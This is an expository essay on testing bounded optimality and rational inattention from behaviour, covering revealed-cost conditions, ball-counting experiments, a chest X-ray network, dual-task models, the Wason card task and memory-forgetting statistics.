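Suppose a sorter switches from the seven-second rule to the two-second rule when the cost per second rises from 0.02 to 0.06. The switch is in the right direction, but both choices are optimal only if the difference in quality between the rules is between 0.1 and 0.3, and it is actually 0.5. The sorter should have kept using the seven-second rule at a cost of 0.06. If the cost had risen to 0.2 instead, the upper limit would be 1, and the switch would be optimal.

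The comparison between two costs is valid only if nothing else about the environment has changed. A sorter that slows down from 2 seconds to 7 when the cost rises from 0.01 to 0.02 fails the test. But if the deadline also moved from 3 seconds to 8, both choices are optimal, because only the two-second rule could finish in time at first. An observer who is free to say that the deadline moved can therefore call any such slowdown optimal.

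## What is ruled out when the machine is unknown but stays the same across tasks?

An observer could test the mail sorter by raising the cost of each second, without knowing how accurate its rules were. Economists have a more general version of this test for agents that decide how much to find out before they act. The observer needs to know what the agent stands to gain in each task, but not what it costs the agent to find things out, as long as that cost stays the same across tasks.

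### Paying for information

*Rational inattention* is the theory that people choose what to pay attention to by weighing the benefit of information against the cost of getting it. The agent doesn't know the state of the world, for example whether a screen shows more red balls or more blue ones. It chooses how to look, receives a signal, and then acts on it. A way of looking is called an *information structure*, written $\pi$, and it specifies how likely each signal is in each state. For example, a careful count gives a correct signal more often than a glance does.

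This is bounded optimality with an unknown machine. The possible states are the environments, and their prior probabilities $\mu(\omega)$ are the weights $p(E)$. The payoff $u(a, \omega)$ of action $a$ in state $\omega$ is the performance measure. A program consists of an information structure and a rule for turning signals into actions. The observer knows everything except the machine, which enters as a cost function $K$. In a task $A$, the agent chooses $\pi$ to maximise

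$$G(A, \pi) - K(\pi)$$

where $G(A, \pi)$ is the expected payoff if the agent responds to every signal as well as possible. An information structure that the machine can't produce has an infinite cost. A machine of Russell and Subramanian's kind, which either can or can't run a program, is the special case where every cost is zero or infinite.

### The two conditions

Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, worked out which behaviour fits some cost function and which fits none. Their data are the probabilities $P_A(a \mid \omega)$ with which the agent takes each action in each state, which an experimenter can estimate by repeating a task many times. Ordinary records of choices don't include the state. For example, a shopper who buys a kettle that another shop sells for less may prefer the first shop, or may not have noticed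 the lower price. Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, describes this as a conflation of utility and perception. An experimenter who knows the state can tell how often the agent was mistaken.

The first condition is *no improving action switches*. For every action $a$ that the agent takes in a task and every alternative $b$,

$$\sum_\omega \mu(\omega) P_A(a \mid \omega)\, u(a, \omega) \;\geq\; \sum_\omega \mu(\omega) P_A(a \mid \omega)\, u(b, \omega)$$

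An agent that violated this would gain by doing $b$ whenever it now does $a$, and it could switch without learning anything more.

The second condition, *no improving attention cycles*, compares tasks that share the same prior. The observer treats each action as if it followed from a single signal and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each state is when the agent takes that action. This gives a revealed information structure $\bar\pi_j$ for each task $A_j$. For any sequence of tasks $A_1, \ldots, A_J$, with $\bar\pi_{J+1}$ standing for $\bar\pi_1$,

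$$\sum_{j=1}^{J} G(A_j, \bar\pi_j) \;\geq\; \sum_{j=1}^{J} G(A_j, \bar\pi_{j+1})$$

The agent can't raise its total payoff by reassigning its ways of gathering information among the tasks. Caplin and Dean proved that some cost function fits the data if and only if both conditions hold.

Suppose an agent wins a prize for correctly naming which of two equally likely states has occurred, so its expected payoff is the prize times its accuracy. The agent is right with probability 0.9 when the prize is 10 and 0.6 when the prize is 20.

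| | Prize of 10 | Prize of 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracies as observed | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.6 × 20 = 12 | 21 |
| Accuracies swapped | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.9 × 20 = 18 | 24 |

No cost function fits this agent. When the prize was 10, the extra 0.3 of accuracy was worth 3 and the agent chose it, so its cost was at most 3. When the prize was 20, the same extra accuracy was worth 6 and the agent went without it, so its cost was at least 6.

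If the agent had been right with probability 0.6 for the small prize and 0.9 for the large one, any extra cost between 3 and 6 would fit. The observer could then also predict that this agent's accuracy with a prize of 15 must lie between 0.6 and 0.9.

### Why the conditions are enough

One direction of Caplin and Dean's proof generalises the example. If the agent optimises, then in each task the way of looking it chose for that task has a payoff, net of cost, at least as high as the way of looking it chose for the next task would have. Summing these inequalities round the cycle leaves only the payoffs, because each cost appears once on each side and cancels.

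The agent may distinguish more signals than its actions reveal, because an observer cannot tell apart two signals that lead to the same action. The inequality still holds for the revealed structures, because merging such signals leaves the payoff in the agent's own task unchanged and cannot raise the payoff in another.

For the other direction, Caplin and Dean treat information structures as objects to match with tasks. The second condition implies that the observed matching has the highest possible total payoff. By a 1957 theorem of Koopmans and Beckmann, there are then prices at which each task's observed structure gives the highest payoff minus its price, and these prices are the costs.

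The cost function constructed this way assigns an infinite cost to every way of looking that the agent never used, but a less contrived one would fit equally well. Caplin and Dean show that whenever some cost function fits the behaviour, so does one in which looking at nothing costs nothing, better information never costs less, and mixing two ways of looking costs no more than the average of their costs. Requiring these sensible properties therefore rules out no additional behaviour.

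Economists have long used a similar method on shoppers. Afriat's theorem (1967) uses inequalities to test whether a person's purchases under different budgets could all maximise the same utility function. *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy, 2021) proved that Caplin and Dean's theorem is a special case of inequalities of this type. Afriat's observer knows the budgets and looks for a utility function, whereas Caplin and Dean's observer knows the utilities and looks for a cost.

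### What has to stay the same

With a single task, the second condition has no effect because there is nothing to swap. In the two-state example, the first condition excludes only agents who are right less than half the time, since they would do better by reversing their answers. An agent who is right 90 per cent of the time for a prize of 10 passes, and so does an agent who is right 60 per cent of the time for a prize of 20. A single agent who did both would fail the second condition.

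Observing an agent on more tasks rules out more patterns of behavior. If an agent has four different accuracies at four different prizes, they can come in 24 orders, and only the order in which accuracy rises with the prize is consistent with bounded optimality on a fixed machine.

But a machine can stay the same across tasks and still fail the second condition. Suppose someone builds a machine that reads the size of the prize, looks carefully if it is 10 and glances if it is 20. It can do nothing else, so it is bounded-optimal by Russell and Subramanian's definition. It fails the second condition because Caplin and Dean assume that the cost of a way of looking doesn't depend on the prize. If the agent could look carefully for a prize of 10, it could have done so for a prize of 20 at the same cost. The test depends entirely on this assumption, which is stronger than assuming that the machine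 stays the same.

Like the sorter that never changes its speed, a machine wired to look the same way whatever the prize still passes.

### Counting red balls

*Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2018) reports four experiments on students at New York University and Columbia. Participants saw 100 balls on a screen, some red and some blue, and chose between actions whose payoffs depended on the number of red balls. They knew beforehand how likely each number was. There was no time limit, so anyone could get every answer right by counting, and very few did. Participants who finished early had to wait for the others, so they gained less by rushing. Each person repeated each task 50 to 75 times with the balls in new positions.

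In the first experiment, 28 people chose between options after seeing either 49 or 51 red balls. One option always paid 50 points. Another paid a few points more with 51 red balls, and 10 or 20 points less with 49. The gain from looking was small, so many people took the safe 50. Dean and Neligh then added a third option, which paid 100 points with 49 red balls and nothing with 51. This made it worth finding out the number, and anyone who found 51 should take the second option.

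With 51 red balls, people chose it 28 per cent of the time before the new option was added and 56 per cent afterwards. This can't happen if people perceive the screen in one fixed way, because adding an option then can't make them choose an old one more often. The experiment therefore rejects machines with one fixed way of perceiving, at least for the group. Individually, 39 per cent of participants showed a significant effect.

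The second experiment tested both of Caplin and Dean's conditions on 52 people. The screen again showed 49 or 51 red balls, each equally likely, and the right answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points towards the chance of winning $40. Here the second condition requires that accuracy never falls as the prize rises. Average accuracy rose from 67 per cent at 5 points to 75 per cent at 95 points.

Of the participants, 81 per cent significantly violated neither condition, 17 per cent violated only the second, and 2 per cent violated only the first. These tests can miss small violations. With 50 answers at each prize, a person's accuracy at two prizes has to differ by about 18 percentage points for the difference to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so someone whose accuracy really fell by eight points as the prize rose would probably have passed. The group averages are more informative, because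 there Dean and Neligh required evidence that the conditions held, and the data supported both.

Some people were right about half the time whatever the prize, some were nearly always right even for 5 points, and others improved as the prize rose. So if they were all optimising, they had different costs, and we can learn little about any one person's machine from their pooled data.

A third experiment, with 54 people, varied the prior probabilities of the states instead of the prize. The second condition rules out nothing here, because the theory lets the cost of a way of looking depend on the prior. The first condition still rules out some behaviour. If there is an 85 per cent chance that "mostly red" is the right answer, answering "mostly blue" makes sense only if that answer is right more than half the time it is given. At that prior, 11 per cent of people significantly violated the condition,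 compared with 2 per cent or fewer at less lopsided priors.

### Cost functions that failed

Much applied work uses one particular cost function. It relies on *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty, which for beliefs $\gamma$ is $H(\gamma) = -\sum_\omega \gamma(\omega) \ln \gamma(\omega)$. The cost of looking is proportional to the expected fall in entropy:

$$K(\mu, \pi) = \kappa \left[ H(\mu) - \sum_\gamma \pi(\gamma) H(\gamma) \right]$$

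Economists call this the Shannon model, after the founder of information theory. It has one unknown number, $\kappa$, and so excludes much more than the general theory. For two equally likely states and a prize $r$ for the right answer, it predicts an accuracy $p$ that satisfies

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{r}{\kappa}$$

One accuracy at one prize therefore fixes the accuracy at every other prize. Applying the formula to Dean and Neligh's group averages gives a different $\kappa$ each time:

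| Prize in points | Average accuracy | $\kappa$ that fits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 7 |
| 40 | 71% | 45 |
| 70 | 72.5% | 72 |
| 95 | 75% | 86 |

If $\kappa$ were 7, people would almost never make a mistake at 95 points. Averaging over people with different values of $\kappa$ could produce some of this mismatch, but it also appears within individuals. Dean and Neligh made 221 comparisons, each of one person's accuracy at two prizes. Accuracy rose significantly less than the Shannon model predicts in 66 of them and significantly more in 8.

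Another version of the model, in which people can gather information without penalty up to a fixed capacity but no further, did worse. In that version people can't learn more when the prize goes up, so any rise in accuracy with the prize refutes it.

The Shannon model also treats all states with the same payoffs alike. In the fourth experiment, 23 people judged whether the number of red balls was above 50. The number could be, for example, anywhere from 41 to 60. The model predicts equal accuracy at 51 and at 60, but accuracy rose by about three percentage points for each ball further from the middle. The cost function does not account for similar quantities being harder to tell apart.

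Dean and Neligh got a much better fit with cost functions that make similar states harder to tell apart and let accuracy respond more slowly to the prize. These functions have three parameters instead of one. The comparison penalised the extra parameters, so the improvement isn't just flexibility, but Dean and Neligh chose the new forms to fix failures they had already seen. New tasks would be a harder test. For such a test, *Predicting Choice from Information Costs*, by Lipnowski and Ravid (2022), shows that consistent behaviour must satisfy exact equations when the cost function is known, smooth and finite, but only inequalities when it is unknown.

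None of these failures refutes the claim that people were optimising at some cost, because that claim puts so few constraints on the machine.

### A network that reads X-rays

In *Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025) applied the same tests to CheXNeXt, a neural network for detecting diseases in chest X-rays. Training adjusts a network to lower a *loss function*, a score for how bad its errors are, so experimenters know and control the performance measure, which they can't do with people.

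Caplin and colleagues trained the network to detect pneumonia, which was present in only 1.3 per cent of the 112,120 X-rays. Because it is so rare, engineers often make errors on images with pneumonia count for more. If $a$ is the network's confidence that there is pneumonia, and $y$ is 1 when there is and 0 when there isn't, the loss is

$$L_\beta(a, y) = -\beta y \ln a - (1 - \beta)(1 - y) \ln(1 - a)$$

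The tasks were three values of the weight $\beta$ (0.7, 0.9 and 0.99). Caplin and colleagues trained the network 400 times for each weight and averaged the results.

The first condition implies that the network will exaggerate by a specific amount. When there is a 10 per cent chance of pneumonia and $\beta$ is 0.99, for example, the best confidence to report is about 92 per cent. The network's scores came close to the predicted ones at all three weights.

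Caplin and colleagues then tested two theories of what it had learned. In the first, training picks the best from a fixed set of feasible ways of learning. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (2025) gives the condition for this theory, which is that what the agent learned for one task must do at least as well on that task as anything it learned for another, because everything it learned was always feasible. The figures below are expected losses, in hundredths, after correcting the scores for the weight in each row.

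| Weight used for scoring | Trained at 0.7 | Trained at 0.9 | Trained at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.750 | 3.752 | 3.762 |
| 0.9 | 3.349 | 3.352 | 3.362 |
| 0.99 | 1.365 | 1.366 | 1.370 |

The network trained at 0.7 has the lowest loss in every row. Someone who cares about errors at a weight of 0.99 would therefore do better to train at 0.7 and correct the scores afterwards. The differences are under half a per cent, but Caplin and colleagues rejected the theory of a fixed feasible set ($p = 0.001$).

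The second theory adds a cost of learning, as Caplin and Dean do, and the data passed its test. The network trained at 0.7 would be better at every weight, but its advantage is smaller at the higher weights, so a high enough cost of learning that way explains why training at those weights didn't produce it.

The data satisfied the condition only narrowly. Training at 0.9 instead of 0.7 raises the loss at a weight of 0.7 by 2.548 units, and training at 0.7 instead of 0.9 lowers the loss at a weight of 0.9 by 2.529. If the second number had been larger, swapping the two networks would have lowered the total loss, and no cost function would have fitted the data. When Caplin and colleagues resampled their data, the condition held exactly in 53 per cent of the samples. They point out that any other assignment of the three networks to the three weights would have failed, but there are only six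 assignments, so a random one has a one-in-six chance of passing.

It is also unclear what the cost represents. Caplin and colleagues call it a *pseudo-cost* and allow that it may have nothing to do with the resources that training uses. For people, there is support outside the data for a cost of looking, since counting a hundred balls over and over is tedious. But an engineer who trains at 0.99 and gets a worse network than training at 0.7 would have produced ends up with a higher loss and may save nothing. By the engineer's own measure, the network isn't bounded-optimal, because the same hardware could run the better one.

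### When the cost or the measure moves

The agent that fails for prizes of 10 and 20 might have done the first task in the morning and the second when it was tired. If its costs rose between the tasks, both choices might have been optimal. If an observer can offer this explanation after seeing the data, the claim that the agent is optimal again rules out only what the first condition rules out.

Practice can cause the opposite error. If the prizes always rise during a session and people get better with practice, accuracy goes up with the prizes even if nobody cares about them.

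Dean and Neligh put the tasks in random order, so order effects should cancel on average across people. These effects can still change a single person's results, because each person does the tasks in only one order. In the second experiment, people were more accurate in the first block of questions than later. When Dean and Neligh dropped that block, the share of people with no significant violation rose from 81 to 88 per cent. Some of the original violations may therefore have come from participants changing during the experiment, although the smaller sample also makes violations harder to detect.

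Higher stakes could also change the machine directly. Someone who panics when the prize is large may find it harder to count, so the same care takes more effort when the prize is 20 than when it is 10. The theory rules this out by subtracting a cost that doesn't depend on the prize. An experimenter can't tell from accuracy alone whether someone is panicking or failing to optimise. Randomising the order doesn't help, because the larger prize would still cause the panic whenever it came.

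The observer also needs to know the payoffs. An observer who equates utility with money may wrongly conclude that a cautious person violated the first condition, because caution can make the safe choice optimal, as it did for the robot that stocked newspapers. This is why Dean and Neligh paid in points that raised the chance of winning a fixed sum. Somebody who maximises expected utility should prefer an even chance of 100 points to a certain 40, however cautious they are about money. Points don't solve the problem for people who violate expected utility theory, as many do in the Allais paradox.

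When the task is to name the right state for a prize, the test needs only the weaker assumption that the agent prefers the larger prize. It doesn't matter how much more the agent values that prize, or whether it also enjoys being right. If the same private reward $v$ is added to both prizes, they become $10 + v$ and $20 + v$, and swapping the accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6 still raises the total by 3. Changing the payoffs can make this agent's behavior consistent with bounded optimality only if the agent is assumed to like 20 no better than 10.

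## Can the machine be identified independently of the behaviour it explains?

An observer who compares an agent's choices across tasks can sometimes show that they aren't optimal for any one fixed machine. But an agent that passes this test may still be using only a small part of what its machine can do. The observer can't rule this out without knowing what the machine is, and behaviour alone doesn't determine that.

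Suppose someone hears twelve digits, earns a point for each one they repeat in the right place, and always repeats the first seven. They may have a memory with seven slots and a program that fills them all, or a memory with twelve slots and a program that stops storing digits after the seventh. Both explanations give the same agent function, so no test with lists of digits can tell them apart. But the person is bounded-optimal only if they have seven slots.

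Behaviour can rule out some machines, because whatever an agent does must be in its machine's feasible set. A person who repeats eight digits, for example, must have enough memory to hold eight. Success can therefore show that a machine is stronger than the observer thought, but failure can't show that it is weak unless the observer already assumes that the agent is making the best use of it.

### One machine can mimic another

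Psychologists faced this problem in the 1970s when they debated whether people store mental images as something like pictures or something like sentences. Anderson (1978) argued that behavioural evidence can't distinguish between such theories, because a suitable change in what a theory assumes about processing can cancel out a change in what it assumes about storage.

To see why, split a theory into three steps. $E$ turns a stimulus $s$ into a stored code, $T$ transforms the code, and $D$ turns the result into a response. Now let $f$ translate every code into a code of some other kind, so that no two codes get the same translation and $f^{-1}$ can translate back. A rival theory can then use the new codes throughout:

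$$E^* = f \circ E, \qquad T^* = f \circ T \circ f^{-1}, \qquad D^* = D \circ f^{-1}$$

Each $f^{-1}$ undoes the $f$ before it, so $D^*(T^*(E^*(s))) = D(T(E(s)))$ for every stimulus. Similarly, a calculator that stored numbers as Roman numerals would give the right sums if it converted them to ordinary digits before adding and back afterwards, and nobody who saw only the sums could tell how it stored the numbers.

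Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. He alleged several fallacies, including the assumption that an invertible function relates the states of rival theories. For example, a picture of a tilted line shows its angle, but the sentence "the line leans left" does not, so the picture cannot be recovered from the sentence. Two theories that differ in this way can predict different behaviour, since only the picture would let someone tell a tilt of 20 degrees from one of 25.

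The rival calculator, which uses Roman numerals, also does more work, because it translates twice for every transformation. It needs faster hardware to match the ordinary calculator's speed. The mimicry is therefore complete only if the observer assumes nothing about the machine's speed.

Physiology can limit the speed of the machine. In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that nerve cells take a few milliseconds to respond, while people recognise familiar things in about half a second. In that time the brain can therefore take at most about a hundred steps in a row. This excludes any rival machine that needs thousands of steps one after another, though not one that does thousands of things at once.

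### What beliefs and goals can't change

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed a way to find the boundary between machine and program. If changing what people believe or want alters their behaviour in a way that makes sense given the new belief or goal, the behaviour depends on the program. Whatever beliefs and goals can't alter in this way belongs to the machine. For example, two lines of equal length look unequal when one ends in arrowheads and the other in arrow tails, even to someone who has measured them. By this criterion, the illusion comes from the machine.

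Pylyshyn used the criterion against the picture theory. When people memorise a map and then scan their image of it, they take longer to get between places that are further apart, as if they were scanning a picture in the head. But when he asked people to imagine a light going out at one place and coming on at another, distance no longer affected the time. He concluded that the longer times reflected what people knew about scanning real maps, and so were poor evidence about the machine.

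The criterion requires a judgement about which changes make sense. Someone who believes there is a wasp in the room may press a button faster because their heart is racing, or because they have decided to finish quickly and leave. Only the decision would count as evidence about the program, but the observer sees the same fast presses either way. To tell the two apart, the observer needs some idea of how a rational person would respond to wasps, but rationality is what they wanted to test.

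Practised skills are a harder case for the criterion. Adults who see the word "green" printed in red ink can't help reading it, and this makes them slower to name the colour of the ink. Because their goals don't stop them from reading, the criterion counts reading as part of the machine, even though people have to learn to read.

In 1980, Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon reported on a student who could at first repeat about seven digits, as most people can. After more than 230 hours of practice he could repeat 79, mainly because he had learned to remember groups of digits as running times. He could still repeat only about six letters. On his first day, an observer would have attributed the seven-digit limit to the machine, because greater motivation would have made little difference. His later improvement showed that the limit depended largely on the program.

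The boundary therefore depends on how long the program has had to adapt. We can treat reading as part of the machine when we claim that someone makes the best use of an hour's practice, but not when we make a claim about what evolution has optimised. Lewis and colleagues accept both kinds of claim, and they also let the machine include knowledge from earlier experience.

The boundary between machine and environment can also be drawn in different places. Herbert Simon wrote in 1955 that the environment "may lie, in part, within the skin of the biological organism". Lewis and colleagues assign the noise in people's vision to the environment in one of their models, and note that they could have assigned it to the agent. An observer has to draw both boundaries in advance. Otherwise, they could excuse any mistake by calling it a habit that was already part of the machine.

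### Letting the payoff choose the strategy

In *Rational Adaptation Under Task and Processing Constraints*, Howes, Lewis and Vera (2009) propose a way to assign credit between the machine and the strategy (their word for the program). Like Lewis and colleagues, they choose the strategy by its payoff on a posited machine and then compare its behaviour with people's.

Signal detection theory, from the 1950s, is a simple forerunner of bounded optimality. A listener has to say whether a burst of noise contains a faint tone. The evidence they hear follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 without a tone or $d'$ with one. The machine is described by $d'$, and the program is a threshold above which the listener says "tone".

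Suppose tones occur on half the trials, and the listener reports 84 per cent of them but also says "tone" on 16 per cent of the trials without one. Then $d'$ is 2 and the threshold is 1, which is optimal if both kinds of mistake cost the same. If a missed tone now costs three times as much as a false alarm, the best threshold becomes

$$\frac{d'}{2} + \frac{\ln(1/3)}{d'} = 1 - 0.55 = 0.45$$

An optimal listener with the same ears should now report 94 per cent of the tones and give false alarms on 33 per cent of the trials without a tone. The observer has measured the machine under one payoff and predicted behaviour under another, with no free parameters left.

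Howes and colleagues apply the same idea to a more complicated machine. Their data come from four experiments that Schumacher and colleagues published in 1999. In one, participants heard a tone and said whether it was high or low. A pattern appeared 50 to 1,000 milliseconds after the tone, and they classified it by pressing a key. Each correct response earned 100 points minus one point for every 10 milliseconds it took. Participants lost 100 points for a mistake or for answering in the wrong order, and they received money in proportion to their points. They also received a bonus for not letting the second task slow the first.

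People respond to the pattern more slowly when it comes soon after the tone. One explanation is that the mind can choose only one response at a time, a *bottleneck* that makes the second response wait. ACT-R, John Anderson's computer model of the mind's fixed machinery, has such a bottleneck. In EPIC, a rival model, the mind can choose both responses at once, and the delay comes from a strategy for keeping them in order.

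Michael Byrne and John Anderson had used ACT-R to reproduce these experiments, and their models accounted for 92 to 99 per cent of the variation in average response times. Howes and colleagues rebuilt the models and ran them with twelve different strategies. For the harder patterns in the experiment with the spoken response, the predicted time at a gap of 50 milliseconds ranged from under 500 milliseconds to over 700, depending on the strategy. Some strategies would have fitted data in which the gap made no difference. The good fit therefore seems to have come mostly from the strategies Byrne and Anderson chose.

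To remove this freedom, Howes and colleagues built a separate machine for each participant. They started with EPIC's published durations for each stage of a response, such as 209 milliseconds to identify a sound. They then scaled these to match the participant's average speed and variability at the longest gap, 1,000 milliseconds, where the two tasks hardly overlap. Each machine had 99 candidate strategies, which differed in which part of the second task they postponed and for how long. The researchers simulated every strategy and kept the one with the highest payoff. They did not use response times at the shorter gaps to choose it.

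The scoring makes some delay worthwhile. Someone who answers in 400 and 500 milliseconds earns 60 + 50 = 110 points. Answering in the wrong order would leave them 210 points worse off, while waiting another 50 milliseconds before the second answer would lose them 5 points. If the wait removes the risk of answering in the wrong order, it is worthwhile whenever that risk is above 2.4 per cent. People whose timing varies more should therefore tend to wait longer. For the six participants in the experiment with spoken responses, the best postponements with easy patterns were 50, 75, 50, 25, 25 and 100 milliseconds.

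Howes and colleagues compared three machines. Two include interference between movements, so that starting the second keypress before the first is ready causes an error. This interference matters only in experiments 1 to 3, where both responses were keypresses. The table gives the share of variation in each participant's second response times that the model accounts for, averaged across participants, followed by the typical prediction error in milliseconds. The last column counts the conditions in which the group's average times fell within the model's margin of error.

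| Machine | Exp. 1 | Exp. 2 | Exp. 3 | Exp. 4 | Conditions matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck and interference | 92%, 51 | 88%, 29 | 82%, 72 | 89%, 30 | 7 of 8 |
| Interference only | 89%, 62 | 84%, 35 | 77%, 80 | 85%, 41 | 5 of 8 |
| Neither | 88%, 67 | 75%, 46 | 72%, 93 | 85%, 41 | 2 of 8 |

All three machines slow the second response when the gap is short, so the slowing itself is not evidence of a bottleneck, but the machine with one does best in every experiment. These figures slightly overstate how well all three do, because two of the ten response times for each participant come from the 1,000-millisecond gap that Howes and colleagues used to set up the machine.

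The predictions also failed in places. Harder patterns slowed people less when the gap was short, by 32 to 44 milliseconds on average, but the machine without a bottleneck predicted a difference of 82 to 142 milliseconds. The bottleneck machine came closer, but was within its margin of error only in experiment 4. The machine without a bottleneck explained 66 per cent of the differences between participants in experiment 4, but only 2, 27 and 8 per cent in the others. Howes and colleagues suggest that some participants needed more practice, or that some of the assumed durations were wrong. Either may be true, but they made both suggestions after seeing the misfit.

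The evidence for the bottleneck also depends on the assumption that people optimise. A machine without a bottleneck could produce the same response times if its program waited longer than necessary. People may well do this, since they lose much less by waiting too long than by answering in the wrong order. Of the 28 participants who missed the optimum, 20 were clearly slower than it. An observer can assume optimality to learn about the machine, or use independent knowledge of the machine to test optimality, but can't do both separately with the same response times. The times can still refute the combination of a particular machine and optimality, and they count heavily against optimal strategies on a machine with neither limit.

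### Mistakes that may not come from the machine

Lewis and colleagues generalise this method and call the search for the best program an *optimal program problem*. The environments to which the agent has adapted need not include the one in which the observer watches it. This gives four kinds of explanation:

| | Adapted to the present task | Adapted to other environments |
|---|---|---|
| **No limits on the machine** | Optimality | Ecological optimality |
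| **Limits on the machine** | Bounded optimality | Ecological bounded optimality |

They add a requirement that helps identify the machine. A theorist who attributes a behaviour to a limit should first show that an agent without that limit would have behaved differently. Otherwise the behaviour is no evidence for the limit. The dual-task models, which are bounded-optimality explanations, meet this requirement because a machine that did both tasks at once without interference or random variation would not need to slow down.

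Their example of ecological optimality is a reasoning puzzle by Peter Wason. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a digit on the other, show A, K, 7 and 2. People have to say which cards they would turn over to check the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 7 on the other". The right answer is the A and the 2, because only an A paired with a digit other than 7 would break the rule. In a 1970 study, 4 per cent of people gave this answer and 46 per cent chose the A and the 7.

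This looks like the work of a machine that is bad at logic. Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater proposed in 1994 that it reflects a sensible way of learning about everyday rules, which usually concern rare things, such as diseases and their symptoms. Lewis and colleagues recast their account as an optimal program problem for a machine with no limits. They calculated the expected score of each answer under two goals, when the properties in the rule are rare (10 per cent of objects have each one) and when they are common (60 per cent):

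| Goal | Answer | Rare | Common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain information | A and 7 | 36.43 | 46.34 |
| Gain information | A and 2 | 30.29 | 86.31 |
| Check the rule | A and 7 | 99 | 76 |
| Check the rule | A and 2 | 100 | 100 |

Choosing the A and the 7 is best only for someone who wants information and is used to rare properties. The model predicts that everyone will choose these cards, and Lewis and colleagues attribute other choices to different goals or a dislike of spending time on the puzzle.

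The third row is also consistent with a limit on the machine. With rare properties, the popular answer scores 99 at checking the rule, and the right one scores 100. If working out that the 2 matters takes more than 1 point of effort, the popular answer is optimal even for someone trying to do exactly what the experimenter asked. A large reward for the right answer might distinguish between the explanations. If every score were ten times higher, the difference would be 10 points, and saving 2 points of effort would no longer justify the mistake.

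### How much anyone has fixed in advance

In none of Lewis and colleagues' three worked examples does other evidence completely fix the machine in advance. The card puzzle puts no limits on the machine, and the dual-task machines use published timings but rescale them for each participant. The third example comes closest, with a task in which people look along a row of six four-letter strings and decide whether all of them are words.

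The model gathers noisy information about each string and moves on when its confidence passes one threshold. It gives its answer when its confidence about the whole row passes another. Lewis and colleagues used earlier research to set the times for preparing and making an eye movement, pressing a button, and sending information from eye to brain. They left the amount of visual noise free. For each level of noise, they searched for the pair of thresholds that earned the most, then compared the results with people's eye movements.

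Participants worked under three payoff schemes, with different weights on speed and accuracy. They looked at each string for longer when accuracy mattered more, and so did the model. When Lewis and colleagues removed all the delays from the machine, it fitted these times worse, even though they chose the best-fitting noise level for each version. The data could therefore still be evidence against a machine, despite the free parameter.

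Timing has so far been more useful than memory span or physiology for identifying the machine independently of the behaviour it explains. One student learned to repeat 79 digits, so a span measured in a single session can be a poor guide to the machine. Feldman and Ballard's hundred-step limit does not restrict how many processes can run in parallel.

Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, treats judgments of rationality as dependent on what counts as success and on the limits of the agent's capacities. They also depend on which programs the theorist has thought of. Howes and colleagues searched 99 strategies for each participant, and the eye-movement model searched pairs of thresholds, but people can probably use many others. If the theorist leaves out a better program, someone who uses it will appear to beat the calculated optimum, and the theorist may wrongly conclude that the machine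 is faster or less noisy than first assumed.

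## Can the environment be measured independently of the behaviour it explains?

An observer who knows the machine can still choose an environment to rationalise anything the machine can do. Researchers have removed this choice by measuring the environment, deriving predictions that hold in every environment, or studying systems they trained themselves.

### Headlines, speech to children and mail

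People forget quickly at first and then more slowly. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus published the classic measurements in 1885. He learned lists of nonsense syllables, relearned them after delays of 20 minutes to 31 days, and recorded how much effort the earlier learning saved him. After $T$ hours the saving was roughly $47.56\,T^{-0.126}$ per cent, or about 32 per cent after a day and 21 per cent after a month. This is a *power function*, in which each doubling of the delay reduces the saving by the same proportion, here about 8 per cent. An exponential function, in which the saving falls by the same proportion every hour, fits his data badly, though psychologists had often assumed one.

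John Anderson, the psychologist who developed ACT-R, thought that forgetting might be optimal. Nobody can keep every memory equally available, so in a good memory the items most likely to be needed are the easiest to retrieve. Let $p$ be the probability of needing an item now, $C$ the cost of considering it and $G$ the gain from retrieving it. An optimal memory searches items in decreasing order of $p$ and stops when $pG < C$.

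Testing this idea requires knowing how $p$ falls over time. Anderson first borrowed a mathematical model of library loans, but Herbert Simon objected that the predictions rested on the model's auxiliary assumptions. Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, responded with counts from real records. They couldn't record every demand on people's memories, so they used three substitutes: the words in two years of *New York Times* headlines, the words in recorded speech to children, and the senders of Anderson's own email over nearly five years.

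For each source, they measured how often an item that had appeared in a window of 100 days (or, for the children, 100 utterances) appeared again on the 101st. The first column of numbers gives the chance that an item returned if it had appeared in a share $P$ of the window. The second gives the exponent with which the odds of a return, $p/(1-p)$, fell with the time since the last appearance.

| Source | Chance of a return | Exponent |
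|---|---|---|
| Headlines | $P$ | 0.73 |
| Speech to children | $0.76P$ | 0.77 |
| Mail | $0.9P$ | 0.83 |

Someone who had written to Anderson on 20 of the last 100 days would therefore write on the next day with probability 0.18. In all three sources, a power function of time accounted for more than 98 per cent of the variation in the odds, and an exponential function did not fit.

The counts also reproduced a puzzling fact about practice. People who study something twice do better on a test soon afterwards if the two sessions were close together, but better on a much later test if the sessions were far apart. Words in headlines recur in the same pattern. A word that appears twice in one week and then not for two months was probably part of a brief story, while one whose two appearances were a month apart is more likely to come back.

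The match between memory and the environment is one of shape only. Ebbinghaus's exponent of 0.126 is far below all three in the table, and Anderson and Schooler don't count this against their theory. Suppose the number of memories with need odds $x$ is proportional to $x^{-k}$. The time to reach a memory with odds $q$ depends on how many memories have higher odds:

$$\int_q^\infty a x^{-k}\,dx = \frac{a}{k-1}\,q^{-(k-1)}$$

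If the odds fall with delay as $T^{-c}$, retrieval time grows as $T^{c(k-1)}$, which is still a power function, but its exponent depends on $k$, which Anderson and Schooler did not measure. Their counts therefore rule out exponential forgetting for an optimal memory, but they don't determine whether power-law forgetting is too fast or too slow to be optimal.

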